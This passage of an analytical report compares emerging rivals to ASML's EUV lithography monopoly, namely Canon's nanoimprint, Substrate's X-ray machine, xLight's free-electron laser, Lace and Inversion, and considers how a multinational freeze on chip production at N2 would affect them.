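| Perkin-Elmer | 1973 to 1980 | 78% of scanning projection machines | The stepper |
| GCA | 1980 to 1985 | 55% of early steppers | Nikon's lenses and reliability |
| Nikon, with Canon behind it | 1985 to 2002 | Nikon: 70% of second-generation steppers | Faster machines from ASML, then immersion |
| ASML | Since 2002 | About 94% | |

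The first three shares come from *Architectural Innovation*, a 1990 study by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, and cover sales up to 1986. The last comes from 陳 (2026), *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*, and presumably covers all lithography, since ASML has the whole EUV market.

Henderson and Clark argue that the early leaders understood the components of the new machines, but each new generation put those components together differently, and the leaders' engineers kept solving the problems of the old design. If that also applies to ASML, the danger is more likely to come from a machine that prints in some other way than from a second company making EUV scanners.

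### Canon's nanoimprint

Canon has worked on such a machine since 2004. It puts liquid resin on part of the wafer and presses a mask into it like a stamp. The mask pauses for a fraction of a second while the resin fills its grooves, then shifts sideways to line up with the layer below, as SemiAnalysis describes. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resin, and the machine lifts the mask and moves to the next area. Wavelength doesn't limit the resolution, but the features on the mask have to be the same size as those printed on the wafer, as they were with Perkin-Elmer's machines.

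Canon claims its nanoimprint machine can print lines 14 nm wide and expects to reach 10 nm with better masks (Maruccia, in *Canon challenges ASML supremacy in chip manufacturing*). Each imprint covers 26 by 33 mm, twice the area of a High-NA exposure, so a large AI chip wouldn't need to be stitched together from separate exposures.

Speed and alignment are much weaker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Japan's DNP targets 2027 mass production of 1.4nm nanoimprint templates*, one unit handles about 25 wafers an hour and a cluster of four about 100, less than half the output of one current EUV scanner. Canon specifies an overlay of 4 nm or better. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that layers should line up to within a tenth of the feature size, or 1.4 nm for Canon's finest lines. ASML's latest EUV machines achieve about 0.9 nm.

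Contact between mask and wafer also causes defects. Canon's pilot machine of 2015–16 left about one per square centimetre, and a mask lasted fewer than 100 wafers, by Patsnap's figures. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that survive one imprinted layer is:

$$e^{-DA}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area and $A$ is the area of the chip. With one defect per square centimetre, 37 percent of 1-cm² phone chips would survive, but only 2 percent of 4-cm² AI dies. To lose just 1 percent of those dies per layer, Canon would have had to cut defects about 400-fold. Flash memory is more forgiving because it has spare cells, and the flash makers Kioxia and SK Hynix have reportedly tested Canon's machines. The Texas Institute for Electronics, a research centre backed by Intel and Samsung, received one in 2024.

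Canon told reporters that it did not want to compete directly with EUV, according to Ferra.ru's *Canon начнет выпуск установок для нанопечатной литографии уже в этом году*. Consistent with that, its new 193-nm scanner is for mature chips, and at a Tokyo trade fair in December 2026 it is promoting a version of nanoimprint that flattens wafers (HeadTopics' *キヤノン、ウエハー平坦化技術やArFドライ露光装置を紹介へ* (2026)). Canon expects to sell 227 lithography machines this year, so it doesn't need nanoimprint to succeed at the leading edge. For now, nanoimprint looks like a way to save money on undemanding layers.

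### Substrate's X-ray machine

Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to replace the scanner. It uses a particle accelerator to make X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. MIT researchers made working devices with X-rays in 1972, and IBM built chips that way in the 1990s. But the light source and the optics were difficult, and ordinary lithography kept improving, so the industry had little reason to persist.

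Substrate has published images of 12-nm lines and claims an overlay of 1.6 nm and wafers at half the present cost. The lines are less impressive when the 24-nm gaps between them are counted, because the half-pitch is then 18 nm and a standard EUV scanner can print about 13 nm. A pattern of holes for vertical connections is better evidence. Each hole is 12 nm wide, and the centres of neighbouring holes are as little as 30 nm apart, which Patel and colleagues put in the High-NA class. Their cost model, for a 5-nm process, gives a saving of 25 percent instead of 50, which would still be very large.

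Shorter wavelengths increase random printing errors, which better engineering may not remove. A photon at 6.5 nm carries about twice the energy of an EUV photon, so the same dose contains about half as many photons. The number that lands on a given spot varies randomly, and halving the count makes that variation about 1.4 times ($\sqrt{2}$) as large relative to the total. As a result, some holes fail to open and some lines touch. X-rays also knock loose electrons that blur the pattern, and can damage transistors underneath. Substrate hasn't published its wavelength, wafers per hour or defect counts.

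Substrate ran its tests at American national laboratories and its own site, and Reuters could not verify the images (Particle.news' *Substrate Touts X-Ray Lithography Breakthrough After $100 Million Raise*). Patel and colleagues report that outside contacts consider the machine genuine. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, but they say the analysts who worked on their article had no access to its confidential data. In *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, Hutcheson (2025) was far more sceptical of the company, which had no product for sale. Investors have put $100 million into Substrate at a valuation of over $1 billion.

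Substrate plans to run the machines in its own American fabs and sell chips, so TSMC could not buy one. It also has to develop the rest of a leading-edge process, including etching and deposition, which scanners don't do. Patel and colleagues think volume production could start around the end of the decade in the "absolute best-case scenario". In *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影*, 莊 reports an expert estimate from May 2026 that it will take at least five more years.

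### xLight's shared light source

xLight, a Californian company founded in 2021, would keep ASML's scanners and replace only their light source. Its free-electron laser, like the accelerator that the Tsinghua researchers want to build, gets EUV light from fast electrons steered by magnets. No tin is involved, so no debris coats the mirrors. Each installation would take up about 100 by 50 metres beside the fab and supply many scanners (Jacobs, in *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*).

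The published figures for xLight's laser are not quite consistent. xLight (2026) promises "significantly more power to up to 16 scanners at once". ASML's present sources produce about 600 watts each, so 16 scanners would need more than 9,600 watts. But 陳 gives the laser's theoretical output as about 5,000 watts, or roughly 310 watts per scanner before any losses. xLight's conference slides show ten scanners on one source, which would give each 500 watts at that output. Either the company has a much more powerful laser in mind or 16 scanners is optimistic.

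The American government has already invested in xLight through a $150 million Commerce Department award, finalized in June 2026, for a prototype in Albany, New York (NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026)). An earlier version of the deal would probably have made the government the largest shareholder. xLight was also in talks to raise $350 million (Dina's *xLight EUV bet* (2026)). The company hadn't exposed a wafer by October 2025, and it plans to connect the prototype to an ASML scanner by 2028.

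ASML may not need xLight's help by then. xLight's chairman, the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, claims that its laser would let a scanner process 30 to 40 percent more wafers. ASML has run its own source at 1,000 watts and expects this to raise output by 50 percent, from 220 wafers an hour to about 330, by 2030 (Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026)). According to a JPMorgan note relayed in Tom's Hardware's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, ASML sees no reason to try free-electron lasers. ASML's chief executive has confirmed some technical cooperation with xLight but calls it a long journey.

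An independent maker of EUV light sources has only one possible customer, ASML, which makes its own. The Japanese company Gigaphoton has already faced this problem. Its tin-and-laser source reached 118 watts in a ten-minute test in late 2014, according to Tom's Hardware, but ASML had bought Cymer the year before and stayed with Cymer's design.

xLight hopes eventually to supply light at wavelengths as short as 2 nm, which could print finer patterns. Today's mirrors wouldn't reflect that light, so somebody would have to build a new scanner around it.

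### Earlier-stage entrants, and who would control them

Lace Lithography in Norway uses a beam of excited helium atoms instead of light. The company claims this could improve resolution tenfold, has raised a little over $60 million and hopes to have a first machine around 2029, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Norsk elektronstråle utmanar ASML:s EUV-ljus*. It presented results at a lithography conference in 2026. Inversion Semiconductor in San Francisco wants to make short-wavelength light with a laser-driven accelerator, which it claims could speed up chipmaking 15-fold. 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026) reports that it has received $500,000 from investors and a share of a $750,000 government award. The company says a test machine is years away.

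| Company | What it would do to ASML | Wafers per hour | Next date | Government in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon | Replace scanners on some layers | About 100 for four units | On sale since 2023 | Japan |
| Substrate | Replace scanners in its own fabs | Not published | First customer designs in 2028 | United States |
| xLight | Add to ASML's scanners | 30–40% above today's EUV | Test wafers by 2028 | United States |
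| Lace | Replace scanners | Not published | First machine around 2029 | Norway |
| Inversion | Replace scanners | 15 times today's, it claims | None | United States |

Apart from Canon's speed, everything in the table about performance and dates is the company's own claim.

If these companies succeed, control would mostly shift towards Washington. Substrate would be easy to supervise, because its machines would never leave its own plants. xLight describes its light as a "utility-scale service", and a government that could switch off a whole fab's light could impose a sanction faster than by withdrawing ASML's engineers. But Norway might have to write a new rule before it could stop exports of a machine that uses a beam of neutral atoms. The Wassenaar list covers optical, X-ray and imprint machines, and a neutral-atom machine doesn't clearly fit any of those entries.

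### How long the monopoly might last

EUV took nine years to go from ASML's first pre-production scanner in 2010 to commercial use in 2019. If Substrate's 2025 demonstration was at a comparable stage, which is a generous assumption, its technology would reach the market in 2034 at the same pace. Canon's machine covers only some layers, and xLight's would leave ASML as the only seller of complete scanners. ASML will therefore probably keep its monopoly among its present customers into the early 2030s. The mid-2030s are much harder to predict, because they depend on one or two start-ups whose main results have not been independently checked.

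Elon Musk has praised free-electron lasers as an alternative light source, but his Terafab project will reportedly get its first ASML scanner in mid-2027. Terafab plans to use Intel's 14A process, and an untested light source might require changes to the masks and resists as well as the machine (Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* (2026)).

### What a freeze would do to the rivals

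If governments froze the industry at N2 from 2027 to 2032, none of the four start-ups would yet have a commercial product when the freeze began. Lace would suffer most because its selling point is resolution, and chipmakers in participating countries could not use finer patterns until at least 2032.

There would still be a market for cheaper printing under a production cap. TSMC already needs several exposures for the tightest wiring at N2, according to Patel and colleagues, so a machine that needed only one would cut the cost of a permitted node. Chipmakers that can't compete on nodes would care more about cost than they do now. Substrate could legally keep raising money to make N2-class chips more cheaply. But it claims that the same machine can print 1-nm-class layers in single exposures, so by the time a cap ended, a better tool than ASML's could already be running in American fabs. The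 research ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might prevent that, but it would close companies that the American government partly owns.

Earlier leaders in lithography mostly lost their position when chipmakers needed finer features, and a freeze would take away those chances for a rival to displace ASML. But under a freeze a rival would only have to meet the requirements of N2, whereas now it has to catch up with a machine that ASML improves every year.

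The agreement would make a rival machine more valuable to a country outside it. On the earlier estimate, an A14 wafer gives about 1.35 times as much computing as an N2 wafer. If N2 wafers sell for $30,000, an A14 wafer is worth about $10,500 more, and a fab making 20,000 a month would earn an extra $2.5 billion a year. About three years of that extra revenue would cover what ASML spent on EUV research, ignoring the cost of the fab. Members of the agreement would presumably refuse to buy such chips, but that might not matter to a government that wanted them for its own AI developers or armed forces.

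Some people already want a second EUV supply chain for reasons other than escaping a freeze. Siddharth Yadav and Khush Advani of ORF Middle East, a think tank, propose that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India build a competing EUV scanner together. Japan would contribute materials, South Korea its fabs, the Emirates money and India engineers. They don't say who would make the mirrors. If Japan and South Korea joined a freeze, the Emirates and India would also lack a resist supplier and a leading-edge fab, so keeping Japan and South Korea in the freeze matters more than getting every country to sign.

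Lack of money would not stop an outsider. The four start-ups have together raised, or are trying to raise, about $710 million, less than the price of two High-NA scanners. Participating governments could afford to buy all four start-ups, and the United States could block a foreign purchase of the three that are American. It would find it harder to stop their engineers from taking jobs abroad, as former ASML engineers did in Shenzhen.
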